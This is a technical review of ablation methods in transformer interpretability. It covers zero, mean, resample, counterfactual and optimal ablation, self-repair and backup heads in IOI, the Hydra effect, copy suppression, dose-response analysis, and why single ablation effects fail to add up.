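| Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation | 0.590 | 0.828 | 0.825 | 0.833 | 1 | 0.907 |
| Average loss over all components | 0.0584 | 0.0559 | 0.0405 | 0.0412 | 0.0296 | 0.0035 |

For half of the components, at least 89 percent of the zero-ablation loss comes from the choice of replacement rather than from missing information. The ranking of components also changes, most of all under zero ablation. Li and Janson use counterfactual ablation as the benchmark because an altered IOI prompt shares nearly all its tokens with the original, so it can introduce little conflicting information. A high correlation with this benchmark shows that a method agrees with counterfactual ablation, but not that either is correct.

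Optimal and counterfactual ablation also agree less than the median suggests. The mean loss over all components is more than eight times as large under counterfactual ablation as under optimal ablation. The two methods must therefore differ most on the few components with large effects, which are usually the ones experimenters care about.

Additional evidence comes from circuits, small sets of components and connections that are supposed to perform a task by themselves. Experimenters test a circuit by ablating everything outside it. Li and Janson used an automated search to find circuits for IOI and compared them with the one Wang and colleagues had worked out by hand. With mean, resample or counterfactual ablation, the search found circuits with fewer connections and 84 to 85 percent less loss than the manual circuit. With optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size had only 29 percent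 less loss than the manual one. Li and Janson take this as a sign that spoofing accounts for much of the loss measured with the other methods, because the manual circuit rests on detailed study of what each head does. The gap may also be smaller because the constants fitted in optimal ablation make up for something the manual circuit lacks.

### Is the minimum the right measure of importance?

The minimum is a good measure of how much the model needs the information a component carries. If two replacements both remove all of that information and one does less harm, missing information can't explain the extra harm from the other. The minimum is a weaker guide to how much the model uses the component, because the best constant may activate mechanisms that are normally inactive. Li and Janson acknowledge this but think it unlikely on complex tasks, where idle mechanisms would waste the model's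 capacity. One reason to doubt this is that GPT-2 has heads that take over from its name movers, which shows that a model can contain substitutes for components it normally uses.

Even the best constant may leave some spoofing. If a later part of the model depends only on whether the component's output is positive, every constant will register as either positive or not, and none can represent missing information. The lowest loss over all constants then overstates the increase in loss from deletion alone.

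Another line of work defines importance by the worst case. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) splits a network's weight matrices into smaller pieces and counts pieces as unimportant only if the output stays the same however much they are ablated, alone or in any combination. Testing every combination would take too many runs, so *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses random ablation strengths together with strengths chosen by gradient ascent to do as much damage as possible.

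The two standards give different results for the squaring model when applied to whole components. The component is unimportant under optimal ablation, because a constant +1 works just as well. It is important under the worst-case standard, because halving its output changes the square from 1 to 0.25. The results differ because the model depends on the size of the component's output but not on any information it carries.

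*Thinking Sparks!* uses zero ablation as a deliberately harsh test, partly because mean ablation had often shown little difference between groups of heads in preliminary experiments. The paper treats a large drop in performance only as evidence that the model needs the heads when the alternative is removing them completely, which is a narrow enough claim for zero ablation to support.

### The case for resampling

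"Causal Scrubbing", which introduces a method for testing explanations of a model by swapping activations between inputs, favors resample ablation over both zero and mean ablation. Its first objection is that replacing activations with zero or their mean takes the model outside its normal range of activations in an unprincipled way. If a component's outputs formed a ring, for example, their mean would lie in the empty middle.

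Another objection is that replacing a component's output with a constant can push every prediction in the same direction. Suppose a model predicts a quantity, and the ablation raises all its predictions. The component will look useful on data where the model already guesses too high, and harmful on data where it guesses too low. Both results could occur even if the component did nothing relevant on either set.

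Their remaining objection concerns variation in a component's output. They imagine a model with three modules that normally relies on the first two. Because of dropout during training, it can switch to the third module when the second is missing, with almost no loss in performance. Zero or mean ablation of the second module triggers this switch, so the second module looks irrelevant. Resample ablation doesn't trigger it, so the model keeps using the second module's output, which is now wrong, and performs much worse.

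This example shows that resampling can reveal that a model uses a component when zero and mean ablation don't. Zero and mean ablation still correctly show that the model doesn't need the second module. Li and Janson would classify the extra damage from resampling as spoofing. It makes sense to include that damage when testing whether the model acts on a component's output, but not when testing whether the model could manage without the component.

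Resample ablation keeps the component's own value within its normal range, but placing that value among activations from a different input can still produce a combination that never occurs naturally. Counterfactual ablation reduces this mismatch by keeping the two inputs similar. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, bases its evaluations on counterfactual inputs, citing the argument that components then take only values they would actually produce.

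### How the replacement defines the task

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, agree that mean and resample ablation keep a model closer to its normal activations than zero ablation does. But they argue that often no single method is correct, because the replacement activations partly determine what task the experiment tests. Mean and resample ablation remove only the information that varies across the reference distribution and preserve whatever its inputs have in common.

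Every IOI prompt, for instance, should be completed with a name. If the reference distribution consists of similar prompts, the replacement still carries the information that a name comes next, and the experiment tests only how the model chooses between names. Zero ablation also removes the information that a name comes next. Suppose the task for the 4-or-6 model includes only inputs on which the component outputs 6. Mean ablation over those inputs leaves the loss unchanged, mean ablation over all inputs raises it by 1, and zero ablation raises it by 36. Optimal ablation, which uses the best constant, also leaves the loss unchanged on this task, so its result still depends on the data.

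Miller and colleagues demonstrate the problem on a tiny transformer compiled from a known program. The program computes the proportion of characters so far that are the letter x. One connection, from the input to an attention head, supplies only the position of each token. Positions are the same for every input, so resample ablation of this connection changes nothing, while zero ablation removes information the program needs. Earlier researchers had used zero ablation to define the correct circuit and resample ablation to search for it, and their three search methods appeared to fail. When Miller and colleagues used resample ablation to define the circuit as well, all three methods recovered it perfectly.

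Wang and colleagues reported that the IOI circuit reproduces 87 percent of the full model's logit difference when mean ablation removes the other heads' normal output. Miller and colleagues retested the circuit with resample ablation and found lower figures. When they ablated individual connections instead of whole heads, at the token positions the circuit specifies, the median rose well above 100 percent. Dividing the circuit's logit difference by the full model's for each prompt and then averaging the ratios also gave a much higher figure than dividing the two averages.

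The result of mean ablation also depends on how many prompts the mean is taken over. Wang and colleagues averaged over only about seven prompts per template, and when Miller and colleagues used more, the circuit scored higher. An average over a few prompts probably still contains some information about particular names, which would push the model toward wrong answers. Li and Janson had a related problem because their prompts differed in length. Only the longest prompt had a token at the last position, so the mean there would have been that prompt's own activation. They avoided this by pooling the later positions.

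The choice of counterfactual input has the same effect as the choice of reference distribution. Mueller and colleagues note that replacing a name in an IOI prompt with a random one changes the task from producing the correct name to choosing the correct name over a random one.

Zero ablation can be the most damaging method in one test and the least damaging in another. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) tests the same circuits in two ways. Removing a circuit broke the model's prediction in 81 percent of cases with zero ablation, 74 percent with mean ablation and 75 percent with resample ablation. Keeping only the circuit and replacing everything else preserved the prediction in 33 percent of cases with zero ablation, 5 percent with mean ablation and 3 percent with resample ablation. Zero ablation preserves the prediction most often in the second test because some components outside the circuit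 lower the predicted token's logit. Setting everything outside the circuit to zero removes that effect, and the logit can end up higher than in the intact model.

An experiment from May 2026 shows how the choice of ablation method can change which head a researcher picks out. The experimenter had used a sparse autoencoder to find a feature in Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, that responds when a word or phrase occurs for the second time, and then looked for the attention head in layer 12 that drives this feature. Zero ablation pointed to head 3, because zeroing that head reduced the feature's activation by 57 percent. Mean ablation of the same head raised the activation by 7 percent. The largest change reported under mean ablation was a 14 percent rise from ablating head 2, which had almost no effect under zero ablation.

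The experimenter concluded that the apparent link between head 3 and the feature had disappeared, but mean ablation could have hidden a real link. The mean came from the test prompts, which all contained a repeated token. If head 3 signals repetition in the same way on all of them, its mean output contains that signal too, and mean ablation can't remove it. Using a mean over text without repetitions would help to separate the two explanations. The experiment covered one layer of one model and measured a feature's activation, not the loss.

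### When unusual activations mislead

In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) examine when activations outside the normal range are a problem. They measured three widely used interventions, including replacing activations with a sparse autoencoder's output, and found that all three moved activations away from their natural distribution. They stress that this shift alone doesn't invalidate the methods.

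A change to a model's activations is harmless to many claims if the later computation doesn't depend on it. For example, if the next step multiplies a vector h by a matrix W, adding any vector v with Wv = 0 has no effect, since W(h + v) = Wh. Grant and colleagues extend this to the rest of the network, calling a change behaviorally null if the output stays the same for every input under study. Such a change is harmless only to claims about the rest of the network as a whole, because the layers in between may still process the changed activations differently.

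Activations outside the normal range can mislead when they activate a pathway that is silent in normal operation. Grant and colleagues construct a small network that assigns an input to class A if the sum of three hidden units is positive. The units read a vector with four entries and output zero whenever the following expressions are negative:

- Unit 1: 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5
- Unit 2: h₂ − 0.5
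- Unit 3: h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

The natural class-A vectors are (1, 0, 1, 0), which activates unit 1, and (0, 1, 1, 0), which activates unit 2. The natural class-B vectors, (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1), activate no unit. To turn B into A, an experimenter adds the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding this to the first class-B vector makes the network recognize class A, but only because the resulting vector activates unit 3, which no natural input does. The experiment appears to confirm a hypothesis about how the network recognizes class A, although the network doesn't normally use unit 3 to do so.

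Mean ablation can fail in the same network. The average of the two class-A vectors is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), and all three units output zero for it. If the experimenter replaces either class-A vector with this average, the network no longer assigns the input to class A, even though the average is computed only from class-A examples.

An intervention may also appear harmless because its effects show up only in other contexts. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a context signal to their network. Normally, the network can't output class C when the signal is below 1. After the intervention, it outputs class C once the signal exceeds 0.75. An experimenter who tested only signals of 0.75 or less would see no change.

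How much the abnormal activations caused by ablation matter depends on the claim. If the claim is that deleting a head makes the model worse, they belong in the measurement because they are part of what the deletion does. But they are a source of error for claims about how the intact model computes its answer, so the experimenter then needs other evidence, such as a control disturbance of the same size.

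### Percentages of loss recovered

The choice of ablation also sets the baseline for the percentage of loss recovered, the measure of sparse autoencoders that Gao and colleagues criticized:

loss recovered = (ablated loss − reconstruction loss) / (ablated loss − intact loss)

*Beyond Redundancy* (2025) computes the ablated loss with zero ablation. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses mean ablation, which it calls the more demanding baseline because the average activation already supplies features common to many tokens.

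Suppose the autoencoder raises the loss by 0.2 nats, from 3.0 to 3.2. If zero ablation gives a loss of 8.0, the autoencoder recovers 4.8 of the 5.0 nats that ablation adds, or 96 percent. If mean ablation gives a loss of 4.0, the same autoencoder recovers 0.8 of 1.0 nats, or 80 percent.

Circuit scores have the same weakness. Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness by dividing the circuit's improvement over a fully ablated model by the intact model's improvement over the same ablated model. Suppose the logit difference between two answers is 3 in the intact model and 2 in the circuit. If the difference is 0 in the fully ablated model, the circuit scores 67 percent. If counterfactual ablation reverses the difference to −3, the same circuit scores 83 percent.

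Percentages from different places in a network are also hard to compare. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a collection of sparse autoencoders for Google's Gemma 2 models, notes that mean-ablating the residual stream raises the loss far more than mean-ablating a single layer's output. If ablating the stream raises the loss by 1.0 nats and ablating one layer's output raises it by 0.1, then an autoencoder that adds 0.2 nats on the stream and one that adds 0.02 on the layer's output both recover 80 percent. *Gemma Scope* avoids this problem by using the plain loss increase as its primary metric.

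## How do other components make up for an ablated one?

When an experimenter replaces a component's output, every later component runs on a changed residual stream. Some of them change their outputs in ways that restore part of the lost performance, an effect called self-repair. The loss increase measures only the damage that remains. A small increase can therefore mean that the component contributed little, or that it contributed a lot and later components compensated for the ablation.

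### The backup heads of the IOI task

Wang and colleagues came across self-repair while checking whether they had missed any name movers. They mean-ablated the three they had found, and the logit difference fell by only 5 percent. They then repeated their search for heads that directly affect the output in the ablated model. Heads that had helped only slightly before were now the main contributors.

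From these they picked eight heads that belonged to no other group and had an effect above 2 percent, and named them backup name movers. In the intact model, only four of the eight behaved much like name movers. Two others attended equally to both names and copied both, and the last two attended mainly to the giver's name, which is the wrong answer. Heads that normally push against the correct name also helped compensate. After the ablation, head 11.10 opposed the correct name less, and head 10.7 favored it.

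The size of the remaining drop depends on the setup. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, report a drop of 0.28 from 2.57, or 11 percent, for the same three heads. They also prove that a completely dormant backup can look exactly like an irrelevant component until the primary heads are removed.

### Direct and total effects

Measuring self-repair takes two numbers for the same ablation. The total effect is the change in the output when all later components respond to the replacement, which is what an ordinary ablation measures. The direct effect is the change when the experimenter holds every other component at its value from the intact run, so that only the ablated component's own contribution to the final sum differs. Self-repair is the gap between them:

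self-repair = total effect − direct effect

The output here is usually the logit of the correct next token. Because the residual stream is a sum, the experimenter can calculate a component's direct contribution from the intact run alone. To do this, they convert only that component's output into logits and keep the final normalization's divisor fixed.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the example of a head that adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. If nothing else changed, ablating the head would lower the logit by 0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. If the correct token had a probability of one half before the ablation and the other logits stay the same, the loss rises by 0.10 nats, rather than 0.28 without self-repair.

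Later components can also make the damage worse. If the logit in this example fell by 0.8, the formula would give −0.3. Rushing and Nanda call this downstream breakage, because later components perform worse without the head. But a negative result can also mean that later components have offset the ablation's effect. Ablating a head that lowers the correct logit by 0.5 should raise that logit by 0.5. If later components reduce that increase to 0.2, the result is again −0.3.

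Repair and breakage can occur in the same run, and the formula gives only their sum. For a component that works mainly through others, it also can't show how much worse the damage would have been without compensation. An early head may add almost nothing to the logits and still supply information that many later heads need. Its direct effect is close to zero, so the formula counts nearly all the damage from ablating it as breakage.

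### The Hydra effect

Self-repair also occurs in models other than GPT-2 and on tasks other than IOI. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, using 1,209 prompts from Counterfact, a collection of statements about facts such as which sport Honus Wagner played. For each prompt, they ablated each layer's attention heads together, and each MLP block separately, replacing their outputs with outputs from 15 other prompts. They measured the effect on the logit of the token to which the intact model gave the highest probability.

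For most prompts and layers, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than the direct effect. They had expected it to be at least as large, since an ablation removes a layer's own contribution and may break later layers as well. To find out why, they compared each layer's direct contribution before and after an ablation. On one prompt, for example, ablating the attention heads of layer 18 made those of layer 20 contribute much more, while the contributions of other attention layers barely changed. They named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when it lost one. Late MLP blocks, which lower the logit of the most likely token in the intact model, also compensated by lowering it less after the ablation.

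For ablations in the middle layers, the two responses together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit. Compensation was most regular at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit to the direct effect explained 92 percent of the variance. By that depth, almost all compensation came from MLP blocks.

McGrath and colleagues use two toy models to distinguish these responses. In both, one component outputs its input u unchanged, so x = u, and a later component adds f, so the output is y = x + f.

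- With erasure, f = −x, so the output is always 0.
- With a backup, f = 0 while x = u, and f = u otherwise, so the output is always u.

Setting x to 0 leaves the output unchanged in both models. In the erasure model, this correctly shows that the component makes no difference to the output. In the backup model, the component supplies the whole answer, and the ablation shows only that the model has a substitute. The total effect is therefore misleading in the backup model if it is used to measure how much the intact model uses the component. The direct effect is misleading in the erasure model because it ignores the later cancellation.

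### Single heads on ordinary text

Rushing and Nanda ablated one attention head at a time on ordinary text, whereas the earlier studies used narrow sets of prompts and the Chinchilla experiments ablated whole layers. They ran Pythia-1B, an openly available language model, on a million tokens of the Pile, using resample ablation. They also tested other Pythia models, GPT-2 and Llama. Because a head tends to matter on few tokens, they measured self-repair on the 2 percent of tokens where the head's direct effect was largest.

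Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, in models of different sizes and families. The repair was usually incomplete, so ablating a head still lowered the correct logit slightly but noticeably. It ranged from almost nothing on some tokens to more than the head's own contribution on others, where ablating the head raised the logit. For some heads with substantial direct effects, the size of the direct effect on a token hardly predicted how much ablation changed the logit.

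An experimenter therefore can't recover a head's contribution from its ablation effect by applying a fixed correction, such as adding back 70 percent. Rushing and Nanda argue that ablation can still identify most of the important heads, because heads differ so much in importance that even a large fractional error rarely changes which ones stand out. Ablation is less reliable for heads near the cutoff for importance, especially if some receive more compensation than others.

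### Rescaling by the final normalization

Part of the compensation comes from arithmetic rather than from any component taking over a function. If an ablation shrinks the final vector, the divisor of the final normalization falls from S to S′, and the remaining components' contributions to the logits grow. Rushing and Nanda derive the following formula for a head with no later heads or MLP blocks to respond:

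change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × direct effect of the ablation

Suppose the correct token's logit is 15 above the vocabulary average, the ablated head contributed 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term adds 0.30 and the second subtracts 0.51, so the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5, and the 2 percent change in the divisor offsets more than half of the loss.

The loss may not recover in the same way, because the normalization also amplifies the logits of wrong tokens. If a wrong token also had a logit of 15 and the head didn't affect it, its logit rises to 15.30 while the correct one falls to 14.79. The gap between them is 0.51, slightly more than if the divisor had stayed the same. So self-repair in a single logit can overstate how much of the prediction the model has recovered.

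Rushing and Nanda ablated one head in the last layer of Pythia-160M and found that the divisor shrank on 91 percent of the selected tokens with resample ablation, 99 percent with mean ablation and 100 percent with zero ablation. Across many layers and models, they estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30 percent of a head's direct effect. They calculated this share for each token and capped it between 0 and 100 percent because the raw ratios were often extreme, and they consider the result a rough indication.

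### Copy suppression and backup heads

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2023) explains why ablating the name movers makes head 10.7 push less against the correct name. When earlier components predict a token that has already appeared in the text, this head attends to the earlier occurrence and lowers the token's logit. After "All's fair in love and," for instance, earlier components predict "love." Head 10.7 attends to the "love" already in the text and suppresses that prediction, which makes "war" more likely. When the researchers removed everything the head does except this behavior, it kept 76.9 percent of its effect on GPT-2 small's predictions on ordinary web text.

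In the IOI task, the same mechanism works against the correct answer. The name movers predict a name that occurs earlier in the prompt, and head 10.7 partly suppresses it. Ablating the name movers weakens both the prediction and the suppression. McDougall and colleagues attribute 39 percent of the self-repair in this task to heads 10.7 and 11.10.

The name movers' output makes the suppressing heads attend more to the predicted name and the backup heads attend less to it. Without that output, the backup heads copy the name more and the suppressing heads lower its logit less, so both changes favor the correct answer. It is less clear which part of the output the backup heads respond to. Removing the part that directly raises the correct name's logit hardly changed what most backup heads did.

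### Neurons that erase less

MLP neurons can compensate by the same kind of negative feedback as head 10.7. Suppose a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7x, for a net contribution of 0.3x. Ablating the head also removes the neuron's response, so the logit falls by only 0.3x instead of x, a self-repair of 0.7x. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure.

Much of the compensation in the last MLP block came from a few neurons at a time. For one head in Llama-7B, on more than 40 percent of the selected tokens, the neuron that compensated most, out of 11,008 in that block, made up for at least 10 percent of the head's direct effect. The neurons involved differ between prompts. In a similar test on Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten that compensated most on more than 16 percent of tokens. Many other neurons changed slightly, some in each direction, and their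 effects largely cancelled.

### How much each mechanism contributes

In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) divide self-repair on IOI prompts into three parts that sum to the total. They zero-ablated the ten heads in GPT-2 XL that contribute most to the correct name and left the suppressing heads in place. The rest of the model restored 0.97 of the lost logit difference. Weaker copy suppression supplied 0.32, the other heads and MLP blocks supplied a net 0.51, and the final normalization supplied 0.14. The suppressing heads subtract only 0.41 in the intact model, which limits how much the model can regain by ending suppression alone.

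These proportions change with model size. Gupta and colleagues compared how six Pythia models responded to ablations that removed a direct contribution of 0.5 logits. The model with 410 million parameters restored about 0.55 logits, slightly more than it had lost, while the model with 12 billion restored only about 0.12. One reason is that copy suppression normally subtracts about 1.1 logits in the small model and 0.2 in the large one, so the large model has less suppression to release. Its other heads also compensated less. Gupta and colleagues report the same trend in the OPT family of models.

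A researcher who finds that ablating heads does more damage in a larger model therefore can't conclude that the heads contribute more there, because the larger model may just compensate less. But this evidence comes from a single task, and compensation may change differently with scale on other kinds of text.

### Why would training produce self-repair?

A deployed model doesn't normally lose a head, so it isn't obvious why training would produce self-repair. Wang and colleagues suggested that dropout causes it, because dropout favors models that still work when some of their parts are missing. Dropout may strengthen self-repair but isn't necessary for it, since the Chinchilla model that McGrath and colleagues studied compensates for ablations even though DeepMind trained it without dropout.

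The evidence on whether dropout contributes to self-repair is weak. McDougall and colleagues found weaker copy suppression in Pythia models, which were trained without dropout, than in GPT-2. But GPT-2 uses the same matrix to encode tokens and to produce logits, while Pythia uses two separate ones, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of dropout. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) reports that self-repair of head 9.9 grew as GPT-2 small was trained further on IOI. It suggests dropout as a possible reason but doesn't test this.

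McGrath and colleagues offer another conjecture, which they call "natural dropout." If gradient descent occasionally breaks a component during training, a network with substitutes for it would lose less performance. They present no direct evidence that this happens.

Rushing and Nanda consider a different explanation, the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer improves a provisional guess and several heads can perform the same task. The first head to perform it also changes the residual stream in a way that keeps later heads from repeating it. Ablating that first head leaves the conditions for the task in place, so a later head performs it. In support, they found that the backup heads in GPT-2 small copy names when given the residual stream that normally enters the name movers. However, they noticed no such repair for heads that attend to the previous token or continue repeated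 sequences, though they describe this evidence as anecdotal.

Self-repair may also be a side effect of feedback that helps the intact model. Head 10.7 lowers GPT-2 small's loss by restraining confident repetition, and without its direct contribution the model changes from overconfident to underconfident. In the four smaller Pythia models, the preference for the correct name peaks before the last layer and then declines, while in the two largest it is strongest at the output. Gupta and colleagues suspect that the preference overshoots in the smaller models and that suppression corrects it. The overshoot and the suppression broadly developed together during training, which is consistent with the idea but doesn't establish it.

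### Is every ablation a dose?

If self-repair is a side effect of feedback, the components responsible should already be active before any ablation. In *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (October 2026), Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argue that this is generally the case. They point out that an ordinary ablation can't test this because it compares only two states. A component that switches on after damage can give the same two measurements as one that always responds in proportion to its input. They therefore changed a component's signal in steps.

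They asked four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, to judge statements true or false. Each true statement had a false partner that differed only in the fact it asserted. In every model, one or two neurons accounted for 53 to 57 percent of the model's ability to separate the two classes. Ahmad and colleagues call these neurons the core. If a core neuron's activation is a on the current statement and a′ on its partner, then inserting a value v corresponds to the dose

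dose = 2(m − v)/Δ, where m = (a + a′)/2 and Δ = a′ − a

A dose of +1 leaves the normal activation unchanged. A dose of 0 replaces it with the midpoint, which carries no information about the class, and a dose of −1 replaces it with the partner's activation.

If a component outputs 4 for one class and 6 for the other, m is 5. On an input where it outputs 4, Δ is 2 and zero ablation gives a dose of 2 × 5/2 = +5. Where it outputs 6, Δ is −2 and the dose is −5. Zero ablation therefore multiplies the signal by 5 for one class and by −5 for the other, although the experimenter meant to remove it. Mean ablation gives a dose of 0 for both classes, and resampling gives +1 or −1.

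Mean ablation is less reliable in real models because the midpoint varies from pair to pair. If the two activations in a pair are close together, Δ is small, so even a slight mismatch between the mean and the midpoint gives a large dose. In GPT-2 small, the dose under mean ablation fell outside the range from −1 to +1 on 40 percent of IOI pairs for name mover 9.6 and on 8 percent for head 9.9.

### Counterweights and relays

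Ahmad and colleagues then measured how later parts of the models responded to the dose. They selected neurons and parts of weight matrices whose outputs raise or lower the logits of words related to truth and falsehood. Of these, 81 came after the core and could respond to it. To find a part's contribution E at a given dose, they replaced its activation with the value it takes on the partner statement at the matching dose, and recorded how far the margin in favor of the correct verdict fell. A positive E means that the part supports the correct verdict, and a negative E means that it opposes it. For doses between −1 and +1, they propose

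E = own + γ × dose

Here, *own* is the part's contribution when the core carries no class signal, and γ is the change in its contribution per unit of dose. The paper calls a part with a negative γ a counterweight and one with a positive γ a relay.

One neuron in the Qwen model has an own value of −1.78 on true statements and a γ of −1.16. At the normal dose of +1, the formula gives a contribution of −2.94, which pushes strongly against the correct verdict. At a dose of 0, the contribution is −1.78. Removing the core's signal therefore recovers 1.16 logits, even though the neuron still pushes against the correct verdict and has taken on no new function.

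Of the 81 parts, 68 (52 counterweights and 16 relays) had slopes reliably different from zero. The researchers fitted the lines at doses of +1, 0 and −1, then tested them at +½ and −½. The held-out R² (the share of variance the lines predicted) ranged from 0.65 to 0.91 across the four models. Slopes tended to be steeper for parts whose input weights aligned more closely with the core's output, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. Because this alignment can be calculated without running the model, the correlation suggests that the slopes reflect the trained network and not just the experimental procedure.

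Ahmad and colleagues repeated the experiment on IOI with heads 9.6 and 9.9 as the core. Seven of the ten circuit heads in layers 10 and 11 followed the formula, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7 had the steepest slope, −0.89, about seven times the next steepest. Head 11.10's response was curved, apparently because it responds to the core mainly through head 10.7. When the researchers also controlled 10.7, its response became nearly straight.

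### Does the dose account replace backup heads?

How other components compensate affects what a small loss increase means. If later components always cancel part of a component's contribution, ablation correctly measures its net contribution. If a previously inactive component takes over after the ablation, the loss increase understates how much the intact model uses the ablated component. In both cases, ablation measures how well the model performs without the component.

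The experiments give good evidence that many later parts respond gradually, but weaker evidence that the response is exactly linear. 68 parts passed a test of whether their slopes differ from zero, which doesn't show that their responses form straight lines. The held-out doses also lie between the fitted ones, where almost any smooth curve will predict reasonably well. A quadratic curve through the same three doses predicted them better than the line did. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge this, and they found that the response levels off beyond a dose of −1.

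In the IOI task, a head with a negative slope also doesn't necessarily oppose the correct name. It may favor the name in the intact model and favor it more when the name movers' signal weakens. Such a head could be called both a "backup" and a "counterweight", since McDougall and colleagues had already found that the name movers reduce the backup heads' attention to the name.

Two of the exceptions among the ten heads, 10.1 and 10.6, had slopes indistinguishable from zero. Wang and colleagues had grouped both among the backups most similar to name movers. Their response may have been unnecessary here because the dose experiment didn't ablate the third name mover, 10.0, whereas Wang and colleagues had ablated all three. The result also depends on the reference values, since all ten heads passed with a different choice. Ahmad and colleagues accept that their results don't rule out components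 that barely respond in the intact model and activate only after an ablation.

Ahmad and colleagues estimate that rescaling by the final normalization accounts for at most 4.5 percent of the change in a counterweight's contribution, and at most 0.6 percent at a dose of −1. Rushing and Nanda's estimate of 30 percent is a share of the ablated head's direct effect, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. The interventions also differ. Replacing a head's output with unrelated output tends to shrink the final vector, while swapping in the partner's activation doesn't necessarily do so. Ahmad and colleagues say their limit doesn't apply to ablations that delete a component's output, and they recommend holding the divisor fixed in such experiments.

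The dose account has only been tested narrowly so far. Its main results come from one task, judging statements true or false, at the single position where the model gives its answer. The IOI experiment adds ten heads in one small model. The researchers chose the 81 parts for their truth-related vocabulary, so the proportion of counterweights may be different elsewhere. They also leave open whether the account extends to longer generated answers.

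## Why do the effects of single ablations not add up?

Suppose a model has two parts, and its loss is 0 when it works and 1 when it fails. If either part is enough for the model to work, ablating one leaves the loss at 0, and ablating both raises it to 1. If the model needs both parts, ablating either one raises the loss to 1, and ablating the other too doesn't change it. The single effects sum to 0 in the first case and 2 in the second, but the joint effect is 1 in both.

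The interaction is the part of the joint effect that the single effects don't account for:

interaction = ΔL(A and B) − ΔL(A) − ΔL(B)

The interaction between two parts is the effect of ablating both minus the effects of ablating each alone. It is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1 when either part is enough and 1 − 1 − 1 = −1 when the model needs both. A positive interaction means that the single effects add up to less than the joint damage, and a negative one means that adding the single effects counts some of the damage twice.

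The Shapley value, which game theory uses to divide a group's earnings fairly among its members, can also summarize this experiment. If we ablate the parts one after another in random order, a part's Shapley value is the average rise in loss when that part is ablated. If either part is enough, ablating A raises the loss by 0 when A goes first and by 1 when it goes second, so its value is 0.5. If the model needs both parts, the rises are 1 and 0, so A's value is again 0.5. With two parts, a part's Shapley value always equals its single effect plus half the interaction.

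| | Either part is enough | Both parts are needed | Each part prevents half the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single effects | 0 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 |
| Joint effect | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Interaction | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 |

Shapley values always sum to the joint effect, but they are the same for all three models, so they don't show whether the parts can replace each other. The interaction differs between the models, but it doesn't show how much the parts matter, since it is also 0 for two parts that do nothing. Two interchangeable parts look useless if we measure only their single effects. A full description of two parts takes three numbers, such as the two single effects and the joint effect.

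Interactions also depend on the unit of measurement. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens, and parts A and B each add 2 to the logit difference, for a total of 4. Their effects add up in logits but not in loss, which rises from 0.018 nats to 0.127 when one part is missing and to 0.693 when both are. The joint increase of 0.675 exceeds the sum of the two single increases, 0.109 each, by an interaction of 0.457. This interaction appears even though neither part substitutes for the other, because when a model is confident, its loss rises slowly as the logit difference starts to shrink and faster as it shrinks further. A positive interaction in nats is therefore weak evidence of redundancy unless it also appears in the logits.

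### Overdetermination and preemption

When either of two parts is enough to produce an effect, philosophers of causation call this overdetermination. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, uses this idea to explain what ablation studies overlook. Ablation relies on a counterfactual idea of causation, which the philosopher David Lewis formalized in 1973. An event depends on a cause, in this sense, if it happens with the cause and would not have happened without it. In a standard counterexample, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. The bottle would have broken without Suzy's rock, and also without Billy's, so by this test neither rock made a difference.

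The effects of single ablations can fail to add up even when the components aren't copies of each other. In one of Mueller's examples, two neurons excite a third unit whose output levels off. Suppose that unit applies the logistic function 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), that x is −3 without the two neurons, and that each neuron adds 6. The unit outputs 0.9999 with both neurons, 0.95 with one and 0.05 with neither. Ablating one neuron lowers the output by 0.05, and ablating both lowers it by 0.95. The neurons may detect different things, such as geographical and political terms, and still have the same effect on a narrow set of questions about countries, though their effects would differ on more varied text.

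In a related case, preemption, Suzy's rock hits first and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle was, but Billy's would have broken the bottle if Suzy hadn't thrown. Mueller classifies backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption and suggests that simple ablation reveals the active cause but not the backup. That is true only if the backup is incomplete or the experimenter measures direct effects. If the backup is perfect, ablating only the active component doesn't change the output, just as stopping only Suzy doesn't save the bottle.

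Mueller acknowledged in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Redundancy is common, but the effects of redundant components usually add together, so each component still makes a measurable difference. Partial redundancy can still distort the results, because researchers typically keep only components whose individual effect exceeds some threshold and so can miss redundant ones. Mueller argues that these omissions are systematic. If models store some kinds of information more redundantly than others, ablation studies will consistently miss those kinds.

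One remedy is to restore components as well as ablate them. If either of two parts is enough for the task, an experimenter can ablate both and then restore one. The loss falls from 1 to 0, which shows that the restored part can do the task even though ablating it alone had no effect.

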